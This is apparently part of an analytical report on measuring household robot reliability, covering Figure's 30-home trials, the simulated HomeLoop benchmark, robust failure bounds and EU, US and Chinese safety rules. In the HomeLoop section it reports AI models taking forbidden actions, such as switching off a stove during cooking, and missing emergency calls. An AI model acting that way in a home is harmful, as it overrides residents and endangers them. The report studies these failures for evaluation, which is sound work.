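Figure released about four hours of video, too little for anyone to reconstruct the counts from it. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes one run with four towels that took over five minutes. At that pace, the 87 successful towel runs alone would last more than seven hours.

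Figure's totals match those of the invented 30-home case in the previous section, so the same calculations apply if each home had about 14 trials and the homes were a random sample of some population. The table shows the results for four illustrative values of the intraclass correlation, because the correct value cannot be determined from the totals.

| Intraclass correlation | Equivalent independent trials | 95% interval for the average | Standard deviation between homes | Chance of at least one success in every home |
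|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 420 | 52–61% | 0 points | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 183 | 49–64% | 16 points | 95% |
| 0.3 | 86 | 46–67% | 27 points | 36% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 43–69% | 35 points | 3% |

The last column, calculated with the beta-binomial model, can be used to test the only per-home statement Figure's leaders have made. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026) reports that Adcock and Corey Lynch, Figure's AI director, said the robot had recorded a success in each of the 30 homes. That result makes a correlation of 0.5 unlikely, fits well with 0.1, and does not rule out 0.3.

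Two competitors criticised the results, and the missing counts matter in judging which has the better case. 极客公园 quotes Tony Zhao, chief executive of Sunday Robotics, who argued that useful work requires both reliability and generalisation and pointed out that the robot failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is developing humanoid robots, said the figures prove that systems trained by imitation do not generalise.

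If the robot succeeds about 56% of the time in every home, its skills carry over to new places and the problem is reliability, as Zhao says. If it succeeds 85% of the time in some homes and 25% in others, that supports Ensslen's view to some extent. Either pattern could produce 237 successes, and counts for each home would help tell them apart.

### HomeLoop's results home by home

*HomeLoop*, the simulated study from the opening section, does publish results for each home. Its tasks include responding to a smoke alarm, fetching medicine and watering plants. The researchers ran the model Gemma once on each suitable task. In the ten further homes, it passed 73 of 174 home–task pairs (42%). It would have passed 105 if it had matched its main-house results.

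| Home | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks run | 15 | 19 | 15 | 18 | 17 | 18 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 19 |
| Tasks passed | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Pass rate | 40% | 42% | 53% | 44% | 24% | 33% | 53% | 41% | 53% | 37% |

The pass rates run from 24% to 53%, which looks like a large spread, but chance alone could easily produce it. Write nₕ for the tasks run in home h, kₕ for the tasks passed, and p for the overall pass rate of 42%. If all ten homes were equally hard, the sum

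Σ (kₕ − nₕp)² / [nₕp(1 − p)]

would be about 9 on average. Here it is 5.7. The best estimate of the intraclass correlation is therefore zero, with a 95% upper limit of roughly 0.07.

However, every home had nearly the same list of tasks, so the totals vary less by chance than independent draws would. If that removed a third of the chance variation, the sum would rise to 8.6. There would still be no sign that some homes are harder overall, but the upper limit on the correlation would be higher.

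The homes differ in which tasks go wrong. In 40 pairs, Gemma failed a task it had passed in the main house, and in 8 it passed a task it had failed there, so 28% of outcomes changed. When the researchers repeated all 20 tasks in the main house, only one outcome changed, so randomness in Gemma's behavior explains few of the differences. In the previous section's logistic model, this is evidence for v_ht, the extra difficulty of a particular task in a particular home, but not for u_h, the difficulty of the home as a whole.

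Ordinary features of a home caused some of the failures. In two homes, the robot had to find a mug in an unlit office, and its perception system missed it in the dark. In one of these homes, the robot searched 31 images before switching on the light, and then put the mug on the wrong table. In another home, the camera never captured the watering can.

The most worrying change involves a resident whose cooking sets off the smoke alarm. The correct response is to leave the stove on. Gemma did so in both standard runs in the main house, but it switched the stove off in seven of eight runs in the further homes. In the main house it had interrupted the cooking only in two variant experiments, one in which the researchers showed it the cost of each action and one in which they withheld the camera images, so the standard tests there would have missed this fault. Across all tasks, Gemma took a forbidden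 action in 15 of the 174 runs in the further homes, compared with none of its 40 standard runs in the main house.

The main house also gave a higher pass rate than any of the ten others. The researchers designed it by hand for the benchmark, while the others come from real Swiss floor plans. The study covers one model with one run per pair, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it shows that results from a house built for testing can overstate how well a model does in other houses.

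### Robots that learn in the test home

A robot can also do well in a home because its developers trained it there. In its 2025 post on π0.5, the robotics company Physical Intelligence observed that impressive demonstrations often relied on data from the test scene or very similar settings.

Researchers led from New York University introduced Dobb-E in 2023. They openly trained the robot in the homes where they tested it, by having people demonstrate each task there first. Across ten homes and 109 tasks, the robot then succeeded 81% of the time. That rate measures something different from Figure's 56%, because a Dobb-E household has to teach the robot first. Success rates can also differ between homes because the quality of the demonstrations differs.

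π0.5 needed no data from the test homes. Physical Intelligence tested it on cleaning jobs in three real homes that were absent from its training data, and in mock rooms.

| Study | Homes | Training data from the test homes | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobb-E (2023) | 10 real homes | Demonstrations of each task | Success or failure in each trial |
| π0.5 (2025) | 3 real homes, plus mock rooms | None | Progress through the task, with partial credit |
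| Helix 2.5 (2026) | 30 rented homes | None | Whole task within the time limits, with no safety intervention |
| *HomeLoop* (2026) | 10 simulated homes | None | Every required check on the outcome and the actions taken |

Tests in three homes can show that a robot works somewhere new, but they provide very little information about how much rates vary between homes. If home-level rates are roughly normal, a 95% interval for their standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With an observed standard deviation of 10 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 points to 50, the maximum possible for a rate. Mock rooms do not solve this problem, because their variety depends on what the company chose to build.

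Figure's previous model, Helix 02, also needed data from the place where it would work. 爱范儿 reports that Helix 2.5, with half as much task data, matched Helix 02's single-site success rate in the 30 new homes. Since Helix 02 had data from its site and did no better, some of the failures in the new homes may have little to do with the homes being new. Comparing Helix 2.5's success rate in those homes with its rate in the places where Figure collected its task data would test this more directly.

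### How testers choose the homes

A large sample can still leave out the homes where a robot would struggle. According to 极客公园, a common complaint about earlier Helix demonstrations was that they always took place in well-lit show homes. Its reporter watched the new video and thought the 30 rentals looked like show homes too.

That is one viewer's impression, but renting homes could well have this effect. Owners tend to clear and clean a home before letting it, and a family with young children and pets is unlikely to move out for a robot test. The homes were also all in one metropolitan area. On the other hand, staff scattered the toys widely and did not control how the towels lay, so the starting mess may have been worse than on an ordinary evening. The overall direction of the bias is uncertain, though a company has an obvious reason to prefer homes where its robot does well.

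Suppose that homes like Figure's rentals make up 80% of the homes where the robot will work, and nothing is known about the rest. The average success rate could then be anywhere from 45% (0.8 × 56.4%), if the robot always failed in the other homes, to 65%, if it always succeeded there. Sampling error would widen this range. Figure could help readers judge the bias by stating how many homes it considered, how many it turned down and why.

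*HomeLoop* reports its own selection in enough detail to check:

1. The researchers started with 3,400 real floor plans and lost about 600 that failed an automated audit, for example because of a blocked doorway, or that the software could not furnish.
2. They kept 2,100 varied plans. In a typical home in this collection, 15 of the 20 tasks were possible for the robot.
3. In each of the ten homes they tested, 19 or 20 tasks were possible, so these homes suited the robot unusually well.
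4. Of the 191 possible pairs in those homes, they tested only the 174 that a scripted program had completed.

The last step makes sense for judging a model's decisions, because it avoids penalizing the model for a task that may be impossible. But a resident who asked for one of the other 17 tasks might still have a robot that couldn't do it. Counting all 17 as failures lowers Gemma's pass rate from 42% to 38%.

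### Why success rates do not measure injury risk

Figure counts safety interventions as failures, which makes its success rate a stricter measure. But the 183 failures also include missed time limits and badly folded towels, so readers can't tell from the success rate alone how often staff intervened. They could have intervened in none of the trials or in as many as 44% of them.

Even a separate count of interventions would not give the injury rate. A supervisor who stops the robot's arm may have prevented an injury or may have stepped in unnecessarily, and nobody can tell which from the count.

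Test results also depend on who is present. In the video that 智东西 describes, staff threw objects around the room and a person handed the robot its basket. Adults who expect a robot behave differently from a child who runs under its arm. Zhao also made this point, noting that homes contain fragile objects, children and pets. A test without children cannot measure how often the robot would hurt one, no matter how many tasks it completes.

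The test was also short. Suppose each of the 420 Helix 2.5 trials lasted five minutes and nobody was hurt. That would be 35 hours of operation, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one injury per 12 hours. For a household that uses the robot for an hour a day, the test could not rule out an injury every 12 days. Allowing for differences between homes would weaken the bound further.

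*HomeLoop* includes simulated residents and emergencies, but its success rate gives very different mistakes equal weight. Gemma passed 64% of the hazard tasks in the main house, compared with 43% for OpenAI's Astra. Across all tasks in the standard runs in that house, Astra took a forbidden action in eight runs and missed a required one in two. Gemma took no forbidden actions but missed required ones in eight runs, and across all its main-house tests it made only one of 20 necessary emergency calls. The researchers acknowledge that an unnecessary intervention, such as switching off the stove while someone is cooking, counts as one failed run, the same as a missed emergency, such as leaving an injured resident on the floor.

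## Choosing how large the set of distributions should be

How large the ambiguity set has to be depends on how much the tested homes differ from the homes where the robot will work, which neither Figure's test nor *HomeLoop* measures. *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework for Extreme Event Estimation* (Bai, Lam and Zhang, 2023) proves that if the set contains the true distribution with a given confidence, such as 95%, the worst-case bound holds with at least that confidence.

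If the true distribution lies outside the set, the real failure rate can exceed the calculated bound. In the A/B/C example, a total variation radius of 0.05 allows for up to 7% type C homes and gives a bound of 1.75%. If 12% of customers' homes are type C and the extra ones replace type A homes, the real failure rate is 2.74%.

### A radius for sampling error

The easiest radius to justify is one that covers the error from visiting a limited number of homes. With one type C home among 50, the upper limit of the 95% interval for type C's share was 10.6%, and the worst-case failure rate was about 2.5%. If 2% of the homes in a larger pilot were type C, these figures would fall to 3.6% and 1.1% with 500 homes, and to 2.4% and 0.84% with 5,000.

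These limits apply only to the population that the pilot sampled. If 7% of customers' homes are type C, the limit from 50 homes happens to cover that share, but the limits from the two larger pilots do not. A larger pilot describes its own population more precisely but does not protect against a change of population. Likewise, more training data shrink the sampling term in the bound from Herceg and Antunes, but not the penalty for a shift.

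### Distances between groups of homes

Comparing groups of homes gives some evidence about how much populations differ. Suppose a manufacturer has a main pilot and has also visited the same number of homes in each of 19 other cities. It measures the total variation distance from the pilot to each city and uses the largest as its radius. If the next city is exchangeable with those 19, the chance that its measured distance exceeds the radius is at most 1 in 20, by the same ranking argument as in conformal prediction. With only four other cities, the bound rises to 1 in 5.

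Small groups make the distances look too large. Two groups of 25 homes drawn at random from one population with the pilot's shares are about 0.11 apart on average. Using 0.11 as the radius would raise the bound to 2.9%, even though both groups come from the same population. With 250 homes in each group, the average distance falls to about 0.04.

Many differences between homes also have no effect on the robot. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the robot's results, rather than its surroundings, to detect changes. The method first bounds how badly a policy performs on average in its training environments. If the policy performs too badly in new environments to be consistent with that bound, the method concludes that they are worse for the robot. It can also conclude that they are no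 worse, or reach no conclusion, and it limits the chance that either conclusion is wrong. In experiments with a grasping arm and a drone flying among obstacles, a handful of trials was enough to detect a harmful change.

The pilot in the earlier calculation had an upper bound of 1.41% on its average failure rate. Suppose the robot tries one task in each of 20 randomly chosen homes in a new city and fails in three. At a failure rate of 1.41%, three or more failures would happen only about 0.3% of the time, so the new city is almost certainly worse. Twenty successes would be much weaker evidence that the city is no worse, because its failure rate could still be 14%. Either result applies only to the city tested, but the radius has to cover cities the tester hasn't visited.

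### Limits from housing statistics

Bai and colleagues define the set by facts that the distribution must satisfy, instead of by a radius. For homes, those facts could come from a census or a housing survey.

Suppose a survey finds that 40% of households have a dog, 15% have gaps too narrow for the robot, and 10% have dim rooms. (These numbers are invented.) A type C home has all three, so type C's share can't exceed 10%, the smallest of the three. If the survey also shows that at least half of homes are type A, the worst case is 50% type A, 40% type B and 10% type C:

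0.50 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 1% + 0.10 × 20% = 2.45%

Anyone can check this set against the survey, a considerable advantage over a radius of 0.05. But surveys usually count features one at a time, and the robot fails when they occur together. If the three features were independent, only 0.6% of homes would be type C. A survey that counted homes with the combination could lower the bound far more than one that counted dogs more precisely.

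Limits on a few averages or totals can also allow absurd distributions. Bai and colleagues explain that the worst case under such limits usually puts all the probability on a few points, so they add a condition on the distribution's shape, for example that its density only falls towards the extreme. Suppose that in 10% of homes the narrowest gap is between 50 and 70 cm, and that the robot gets stuck below 60 cm. Without a shape condition, the robot could get stuck in all of these homes. If narrower gaps are never more common than wider ones in that range, it can get stuck in at most half of them, or 5% of all homes.

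In numerical examples, bounds of this kind were correct more often than those from standard methods for extreme events, but were looser. The limits must also hold for the homes of people who buy the robot, which a national survey doesn't guarantee.

### Scenes missing from the pilot

Suppose the pilot found no type C homes and recorded 72% type A and 28% type B. The average failure rate is 0.35%. A ratio cap and a KL set both exclude types that are absent from the pilot, because any multiple of zero is zero and giving an absent type any weight makes the KL divergence infinite. The worst distribution either set can include is therefore 100% type B, with a failure rate of 1%. The sets include this distribution once the ratio cap reaches 3.6 or the KL radius reaches 1.27, and increasing either value further does not raise the worst-case failure rate.

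A total variation set can include new types of home. With a radius of 0.05, the worst-case failure rate is 0.35% + 0.05 × 19.9% = 1.35%, but the tester can calculate this only if they know that type C exists and how often the robot fails there. If the tester's list contains only types A and B, the same radius gives 0.40%.

Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, acknowledge this limitation of KL sets but don't think it matters much in practice, because they apply the divergence to a system's costs and not to its surroundings. Costs often have a long, continuous range, so few values are impossible under the reference. The same approach works for success and failure, because both occurred in the pilot. A KL set over these outcomes can include any failure rate if its radius is large enough. A radius of 0.05 gives an upper bound of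 3.5%. A population with 5% type C homes has an overall failure rate of 1.35%, which needs a radius of only 0.008. However, a radius over outcomes no longer corresponds to anything a surveyor could count in homes.

Falsification can supply the missing knowledge. If none of 50 randomly chosen homes is type C, then at 95% confidence up to 5.8% of homes in that population could be. A tester who has never seen the robot in such a home must allow for it failing every time, which puts the upper bound on the overall failure rate at 6.2%. Suppose falsification then shows that the combination of dim rooms, narrow gaps and a dog causes trouble, and repeated trials in a mock-up give a failure rate of 20%. The bound falls to 1.5% because the tester can use the measured rate instead of assuming the robot always fails. The calculation still leaves out types of home that nobody has thought of.

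### Reporting the bound at every radius

A manufacturer can publish the whole curve instead of choosing one radius. In the original example, with the pilot's shares of 70%, 28% and 2%, the curves start at 0.75% and rise as follows.

| Radius | Total variation bound | KL bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.01 | 0.95% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 1.75% | 1.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 4.7% | 3.5% |

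Readers can also start from the failure rate they would tolerate and find the radius at which the bound reaches it. Namkoong and colleagues call this radius the stability of a system. For a tolerable rate y, it is

I(y) = min { KL(Q‖P) : E_Q[f] ≥ y }

They argue that people can judge an acceptable loss more easily than a plausible amount of distribution shift, and they describe the difficulty of judging the shift as one of the biggest obstacles to using worst-case measures. They compare the approach to the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. Critics could always propose a hidden cause, such as an unrecorded hormone, but its effect would have had to be implausibly large to explain the data.

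| Tolerable failure rate | Homes that must change from type A to type C | Ratio cap | KL radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 1.4 | 0.003 |
| 2% | 6.3% | 2.9 | 0.058 |
| 5% | 21% | 10.5 | 0.39 |

The second column is the easiest to discuss. A regulator who would accept a 2% failure rate has to decide whether type C's share could plausibly be 8.3% instead of 2%. Someone who knows the housing stock may be able to judge that, but hardly anyone could say whether a KL radius of 0.058 is reasonable.

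Robots with the same average failure rate can have different breaking radii. Suppose a second robot fails 0.5% of the time in type A homes, 0.75% in type B and 9.5% in type C. Its average under the pilot's shares is also 0.75%, but 14% of homes would have to change from type A to type C before its failure rate reached 2%. Namkoong and colleagues trained two models on 2015 data to predict who uses healthcare. The models were almost equally accurate on other data from 2015, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years.

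The breaking radius is an estimate. If we use the upper bounds on the three types' failure rates from the 3,000-trial test, the first robot reaches a 2% failure rate after only 2.7% of homes change type, not 6.3%. Namkoong and colleagues prove that, for long-tailed losses, the radius becomes harder to estimate as the tolerable level rises, because it then depends on outcomes that rarely appear in the data.

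### The worst-served share

With a ratio cap of κ, the bound is the average failure rate among the fraction 1/κ of homes where the robot fails most often. Choosing κ therefore means choosing how small a group of homes the bound should protect.

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a subpopulation of at least a share α as any Q that fits inside P:

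P = a · Q + (1 − a) · Q′, with a ≥ α

Here Q′ describes the remaining homes. The subpopulations that meet this definition are exactly the distributions with a ratio cap of 1/α:

1. If Q fits inside P, then a · Q(x) can't exceed P(x), so Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/a, which is at most 1/α.
2. If Q(x)/P(x) is at most 1/α for every x, then P − α · Q is never negative. Dividing it by 1 − α gives a valid Q′.

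The next step is to find the worst Q. Let c be the lowest failure rate within the worst-served share α. Every home outside that share has a rate of c or less. For any Q in the set,

E_Q[f] − c ≤ Σ Q(x) · max(f(x) − c, 0) ≤ (1/α) · Σ P(x) · max(f(x) − c, 0)

Only homes in the worst-served share contribute to the last sum, so the right-hand side equals their average failure rate minus c. The failure rate under any Q is therefore at most that average, and the Q made up of exactly those homes attains it.

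In the example, the worst-served 10% of homes are all the type C homes (2% of the total) and enough type B homes to make up the other 8%. Their average failure rate is (2 × 20% + 8 × 1%)/10 = 4.8%, the same as the bound with a cap of 10.

Li and colleagues suggest setting α to the population share of the smallest group that the evaluator wants to protect. In data on 4,788 patients who took the blood thinner warfarin, they wanted a dosing model to work for people of every race aged 50 or over. The smallest such group made up 5% of patients, so they set α to 5%. All four models they tested had much larger errors in the worst 5% than on average, up to six times as large. A robot evaluator could similarly set α to the share of homes with a wheelchair user, if it most wants to protect those homes.

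They also propose reporting the smallest share of homes for which any group at least that large has an acceptable average failure rate. In the example, if the tolerable failure rate is 2%, that share is 34%. Groups that make up less than 34% of homes may have an average failure rate above 2%.

They also tested models that identify land use in satellite images. On images from 2002 to 2013, four models were about equally accurate, and DenseNet IRM had the lowest average loss. A model based on CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, did best on the worst-share measure. On images from 2016 to 2018, the CLIP model was right 56% of the time and the others 51–53%. For Africa, where all four did worst, it was right 38% of the time and the others 31–33%. This is only one comparison, but the worst-share measure on the older images was a better guide to accuracy on the newer ones than average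 loss was.

The result depends on what the tester records about each home. Suppose 20% of homes have dim rooms, and these include every type C home, with the rest being type B. A tester who records lighting but not gaps or dogs sees the dim homes as one group with an average failure rate of 2.9%. The worst-served tenth of homes then appears to have a failure rate of 2.9% instead of 4.8%. The 4.8% is also an average, and the failure rate in the type C homes within that tenth is 20%.

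Some homes may be hard for any robot, so a high failure rate doesn't always mean that the robot is bad. Similarly, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) points out that the best achievable performance differs between groups of patients. Running a second robot in the same homes would help to identify the hard ones.

### Why noisy results exaggerate the worst tenth

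Raw results exaggerate the differences between homes, so the homes with the worst results include some that are difficult and some where the robot was unlucky. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) warns that small test samples can by chance severely overstate or understate a model's performance in a subgroup.

The invented robot that succeeds 56.4% of the time shows how large the effect can be. Its average failure rate is 43.6%, and the true rates of different homes have a standard deviation of 15.7 points. Suppose the tester visits many homes and runs 14 trials in each. If the rates are roughly normal, the worst tenth can be estimated in several ways:

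| Method | Failure rate for the worst tenth |
|---|---|
| True rates of the worst tenth | 71% |
| Raw results of the homes that did worst | 79% |
| Partially pooled estimates for those homes | 65% |
| Seven trials to pick the homes, the other seven to score them | 62% |
| Population distribution fitted by the hierarchical model | 71% |

The raw results are eight points too high. Even if every home had the same 43.6% failure rate, the worst tenth by raw results would appear to have a 67% rate.

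Partial pooling removes this bias for the homes that did worst in the test, whose true failure rate is about 65%. But some of those homes were unlucky, and some of the hardest homes were lucky enough not to be among them, so 65% is too low for the true worst tenth. To estimate the failure rate of the true worst tenth, the tester should use the population distribution G from the hierarchical model, whose spread excludes chance variation. That estimate depends on the shape chosen for G, and the worst tenth of 30 homes is only three homes.

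Li and colleagues face the same problem, because they never observe the average loss for a given set of attributes. They split the data into parts and use all but one to train a model that predicts loss from the attributes. They apply the model to the remaining part, calculate the worst-share average from the predictions, and correct that average using the gap between actual and predicted losses in the cases with the highest predicted losses. They repeat this for each part and average the results. Because the model is never trained on the cases it is applied to, a case can't enter the worst group merely because its own result was unlucky. The method needs attributes that predict failure, so it can't find a difficult home whose attributes look ordinary.

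### When the tail of the distribution decides the answer

When harm is rare, the most extreme scenes can matter more than all the others. Suppose a robot puts ten objects on a shelf that collapses if their total weight is too high. If very heavy objects are extremely rare, a collapse usually involves several fairly heavy ones, and an ordinary sample of household objects shows how common those are. But if the distribution of weights has a heavy tail, a collapse usually involves one very heavy object, such as a cast-iron pot, that the sample may not contain.

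Huang, Lam and Liu (2024), in *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, prove a general version of this contrast for sums of independent quantities. Cutting off the unseen part of a light tail barely changes the estimated probability of an extreme total, even if the cut is fairly low, but doing the same to a heavy tail can remove almost all of that probability. When they removed the largest 0.1% of values from two heavy-tailed distributions, they eliminated nearly all of a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

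They also estimated probabilities of that size from samples, using sums of ten quantities. For three light-tailed distributions, 1,000 observations gave usable estimates. For three heavy-tailed ones, at least three-quarters of the estimates were still too low with 100,000 observations. Resampling the data didn't reveal the problem. In a heavy-tailed case, the 95% intervals it produced missed the true value far too often until the sample approached 10 million observations.

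They advise first estimating how heavy the tail is. If it is heavy, the sample should be comfortably larger than the number of quantities in the sum divided by the target probability. For the shelf and a collapse rate of 1 in 100,000, that means more than a million objects. A tester who can't collect that many should treat the estimate as probably too low.

An ambiguity set can allow for the unseen tail, but the resulting failure rate then depends largely on the type of set. The table applies four sets to two hypothetical estimates of the rate of harm, 1 in 100,000 tasks and, for a safer robot, 1 in 10 million. The Rényi divergence is related to the KL divergence but penalises large density ratios more heavily.

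| Ambiguity set | Bound if the estimate is 1 in 100,000 | Bound if the estimate is 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.05 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| KL divergence, 0.05 | 1 in 115 | 1 in 200 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, 0.05 | 1 in 1,400 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Ratio cap, 2 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5 million |

With the first two sets, making the robot a hundred times safer hardly changes the bound. The radius accounts for nearly all of it.

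Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, show the same effect for measured quantities such as force. Suppose the test data imply that doubling a force makes it 16 times rarer. A KL set around that model, however small its radius, includes distributions in which doubling a large force barely makes it rarer. Blanchet and Murthy call such worst cases "neither useful nor interesting". In the worst case under a Rényi set of order 2, doubling the force still makes it about four times rarer. Under a Wasserstein set, the tester's choice of distance determines how quickly large forces become rarer in the worst case, as Birghila, Aigner and Engelke found in *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021). If the tester measures distance in plain newtons, doubling the force makes it only two times rarer in the worst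 case, whatever the data imply about the tail.

Blanchet and Murthy apply a Rényi set to 48 years of rainfall in south-west England. The standard estimate of the daily rainfall exceeded once in 100 years is 98.6 mm, with a 95% interval that reaches about 116 mm. With a radius of 0.05, which they estimate by comparing the yearly maxima with the fitted model, the worst case is about 132 mm. This radius allows for the model fitting the records poorly but, like a sampling-error radius, doesn't allow for a change in the climate after the records end.

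### Are the radii arbitrary?

The main objection to this approach is that the tester can get almost any bound by choosing the radius. Li and colleagues make a similar criticism of many existing sets, which they say researchers chose for mathematical convenience and users find hard to interpret. Simulations can't answer this objection, because the researcher also chooses the simulated shift. Herceg and Antunes, for example, kept their shift inside the radius.

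The usual reply is that reporting a single failure rate also involves a choice. Birghila and colleagues note that a set with radius zero contains only the reference distribution. A manufacturer that reports 0.75% from its pilot has therefore chosen a radius of zero and is assuming, implausibly, that its customers' homes have exactly the pilot's mix of types.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify 0.05 or any other number. The manufacturer still has to give a reason for its radius, such as the distances between 19 cities or a survey's limit on type C homes. If it has no such reason, it can publish the curve and let readers judge how much change is plausible.

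Some bounds are also too loose to use. For ordinary task failures, better information often fixes this. Knowing the failure rate for each type of home lowered the total variation bound from 5.75% to 1.75%, which may be tight enough for a buyer to decide. Looseness is a much more serious problem for rare harm. A bound that stays at 1 in 20 however safe the robot becomes is useless. A ratio cap gives a useful number only if somebody can defend a limit on how much more common each dangerous scene is in customers' homes than in the test.

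## Which statements meet regulators' requirements

Regulators must judge whether a household robot is safe enough to sell, even though nobody knows how often each kind of home occurs. European law requires the manufacturer to analyze how the product could hurt people and to take measures that reduce the danger, but it doesn't require a success rate. A statement about failures helps only if it supports that analysis or those measures, and only harmful failures count, since a robot that leaves a towel unfolded breaks no safety rule.

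### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most machines with powered moving parts, but excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use which are not electrically operated furniture" if EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment already cover them. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so manufacturers can argue about whether a humanoid that folds towels is one. INRS, the French institute for occupational safety, reports that the European Commission plans to publish a guide to the regulation's terms by January 2027, which may settle the question.

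*Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation, covers consumer product risks that more specific EU laws do not. It has applied since 13 December 2024, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. A safe product, "under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use", presents no risk or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use". The manufacturer must analyse the risks before sale and, where appropriate, keep its test results on file. Anyone assessing the product must consider children, older people and people with disabilities, and whether the product can learn.

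The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 and applies once somebody has suffered damage. A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. If an injured person has a plausible claim, the court can make the manufacturer disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Test records written for a regulator may therefore be used as evidence in court.

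The rules for AI in machines are still incomplete. In July 2026 the European Union moved machinery out of the main high-risk regime of its AI Act, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. No harmonised standards for AI exist under that regulation yet, but its general safety requirements still apply in full (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Harmonised standards are officially recognised, and a manufacturer that follows them is presumed to comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that without them, manufacturers must base risk assessments on current technical standards and also take account of the state of science to avoid liability.

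The most relevant technical standard is ISO 13482, on service robots. A final draft that will replace the 2014 edition is still in the approval phase, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary of a guide for Robot Magazine, lists the new edition as unpublished, along with four other ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots. The testing company Intertek already advertises a webinar on "EN ISO 13482:2026", in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, so a buyer who sees that label should ask which text the robot was tested against. The industrial standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), can't be used instead because it excludes service robots and consumer products.

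In the United States, a company's main duty for a product already on sale is to report problems. Under section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act, it must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission if it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or poses an "unreasonable risk of serious injury or death". This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. The commission interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours, but normally allows the company up to ten working days to investigate first.

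On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on a planned mandatory standard for the ethical design of humanoid robots (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). It is also consulting on eight other mandatory standards, including ones for the mechanical and electrical safety of humanoids. These are plans to write standards, so they don't yet specify what manufacturers should measure.

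### Hazards, risks and reliability targets

The Machinery Regulation sets out the manufacturer's risk assessment in five steps:

1. Determine the limits of the machine, including its intended use and any "reasonably foreseeable misuse".
2. Identify the hazards and the situations in which they arise.
3. Estimate each risk from the severity of the possible injury and its probability.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
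5. Eliminate the hazard or reduce the risk.

Foreseeable misuse is use in a way not intended in the instructions, but "which may result from readily predictable human behaviour". For example, many households will ignore an instruction to keep the dog out of the kitchen while the robot works, and the manufacturer has to plan for that.

Identifying a hazard requires showing only that harm is possible. The regulation defines a hazard as "a potential source of injury or damage to health", so one scene in which the arm hits a person is enough to establish one, regardless of the base distribution P.

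To show that it has reduced a risk, a manufacturer must compare the risk before and after a change. Suppose a robot hits a child-sized dummy in 12 of 20 runs in a narrow hallway. The manufacturer lowers the robot's speed, repeats the scene 300 times and sees no collisions. By the rule of three, the new collision rate in that hallway is below about 1%, at 95% confidence. This comparison doesn't depend on P either, because the scene is the same before and after.

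The third step again depends on P, because the regulation defines risk as "a combination of the probability and the degree of an injury", and the probability of an injury in homes depends on how many homes have narrow hallways and small children. Foreseeability determines which scenes the manufacturer has to consider, but not how much weight each scene gets, and the five steps contain no method for choosing those weights.

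Numerical reliability targets come from technical standards, whereas the control-system rules in the Machinery Regulation are qualitative. One rule is that "errors in the control system logic shall not lead to hazardous situations". Another requires manufacturers to pay particular attention to ensuring that nothing the machine holds falls or flies out, which makes a dropped plate a safety matter as well as a task failure. No learned policy in the robot tests above comes close to meeting such rules literally. But if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible.

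### Failure probability per hour

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. Engineers first define a safety function, such as "if the bumper touches something, stop the arm within a fifth of a second". They then estimate how often a fault would leave the function unable to work when needed. This estimate is the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, often written PFH.

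ISO 13849-1, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, sorts safety functions into performance levels from a to e. Level d requires a probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) below one in a million, and level e requires one below one in 10 million. IEC 61508, a more general standard, has a similar scale of safety integrity levels.

Engineers calculate PFH from data on components. Suppose the circuit that brakes the arm develops a dangerous fault three times per million hours, and a self-test catches 90% of these faults and stops the robot in time. That leaves 0.3 dangerous faults per million hours. If the bumper contributes 0.1 and the controller 0.2, the total is

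PFH = (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) × 10⁻⁶ = 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The terms are added because a fault in any of the three parts disables the function. Their sum is within the range for level d, although the standard also sets requirements for the system's structure and software. Unlike a part that wears out, a programming error has no known failure rate, so the standards deal with such errors mainly through rules for design, review and testing.

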